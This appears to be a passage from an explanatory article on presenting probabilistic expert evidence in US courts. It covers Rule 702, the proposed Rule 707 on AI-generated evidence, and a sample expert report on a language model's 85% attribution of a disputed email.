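In 2013 the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues used a summary of a theft trial to test how people respond to expert testimony about the strength of evidence. Participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' theorem would require, whether the expert used words or numbers. Some who heard that the evidence weakly supported guilt became less convinced that the defendant was guilty, mostly when the expert used words.

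A likelihood ratio of 5 is weak evidence on either scale, but it should raise a probability of 50% to 83%. Readers may lower their estimate instead, because they expect the prosecution to present its best evidence and conclude that it has nothing better. That inference about the prosecution's case can be fair, but it isn't what the expert's phrase means. Printing the ratio beside the phrase should reduce this error, though the people who saw numbers still changed their minds too little.

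### What a federal judge must find first

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether expert testimony is admissible. Under *Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023), the side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

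The "more likely than not" in this rule applies to the reliability of the testimony, not the truth of its conclusion. The official note from 2000 quotes an appeals court explaining that reliability is a lower requirement than correctness. The model's 0.85 therefore doesn't satisfy Rule 702 just by being above 0.5. A court could admit a well-tested model that gave the employee only a 0.30 probability and exclude an untested one that gave 0.99.

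A ruling that the model is admissible doesn't mean that the court should adopt its 0.85 either. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that the method is reliable. If it is reliable, the probability that the employee sent the email is 0.85. If it isn't, the result conveys nothing, and the probability stays at one in four. The combined probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.61$$

The note lists factors judges can consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. According to the note, judges rarely exclude expert testimony, and cross-examination is the usual way to attack weak evidence.

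In 2023, the rule makers added "more likely than not" to the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been letting jurors weigh reliability requirements that judges should have decided. The rule makers were also concerned about overstated forensic testimony. In Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter recalls being convinced by the presidential advisory council's 2016 report that forensic testimony needed safeguards. According to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, the note to the amended rule tells forensic experts to avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" when their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong.

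Rule 702 covers the document-review model if an expert witness relies on it, but may not if a paralegal who typed in the question just reads out the answer. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

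The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some said the rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already hearing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

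Furman describes a revised draft from May 2026 that covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to get reasonable notice. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, whether its output could be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators had access to it.

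Under the draft note, if nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. The company would probably need such testimony, since nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer.

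Rule 707 isn't in force. In May 2026, the committee decided to study it further before seeking more public comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above it sent the proposal back for revision in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says a symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

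Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay to fill the gap, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as proof that what they say is true. The committee thought the rule probably didn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

The employee might also argue that someone fabricated the email with generative AI. The committee is holding in reserve a working draft of a rule for such claims, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, the employee would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the email was fabricated. The company would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The court's ruling would settle only whether it could consider the email, not who sent it.

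### A report on the disputed email

Using the test on 400 emails, the company's expert could report the model's result like this:

| Part of the report | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Based on its style and content, it is very likely (85%) that the employee wrote the disputed email and not one of the three colleagues with access to the account. |
| Meaning of "very likely" | A probability of 80–95%, as defined in US Intelligence Community Directive 203. |
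| Starting assumption | Before considering the email's text, each of the four people was equally likely to have written it. |
| Material used | The model read the disputed email and samples of each person's writing. It did not read login records, work schedules or witness statements. |
| Test record | The same version of the model, with the same prompt, judged 400 other emails with known senders, 100 from each person. It gave the employee a probability of 80–90% for 40 of them, and the employee had written 34 of those 40 (85%; 95% interval 71–93%). |
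| Strength of the evidence | A result in this range is about 17 times as probable if the employee wrote the email as if a colleague did (95% interval 7–39). |
| Known limits | Nobody disputed who wrote the test emails, and none of them imitated the employee's style. |
| Left to the court | How likely the other evidence makes it that the employee was the sender, whether that evidence overlaps with what the model used, and whether all the evidence together meets the standard of proof. |

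The report gives the probability next to the word because readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment understood the official scale best when the numbers were in the sentence. It leaves out a narrative explanation because a long one could raise the judge's trust without making the conclusion more accurate. The expert could attach the list of phrases for and against the employee.

The intervals are wide because only six of the colleagues' emails fell in the relevant range. The likelihood ratio could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 39. Under the report's starting assumption, even a ratio of 7 gives a probability of about 70%, which meets the civil standard but is below the roughly 75% that judges on average require for clear and convincing evidence.

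The employee's lawyers would probably mainly attack the stated limits, and the company could respond with the harder kind of test, on emails whose authorship was once disputed.

In a criminal trial, the expert should report only the likelihood ratio with its test record, and leave out the 85% and the words "very likely". The 85% is based on the assumption that, before anyone considered the email's text, the employee was as likely as each colleague to have sent it. A jury that presumes innocence does not have to start from that assumption.
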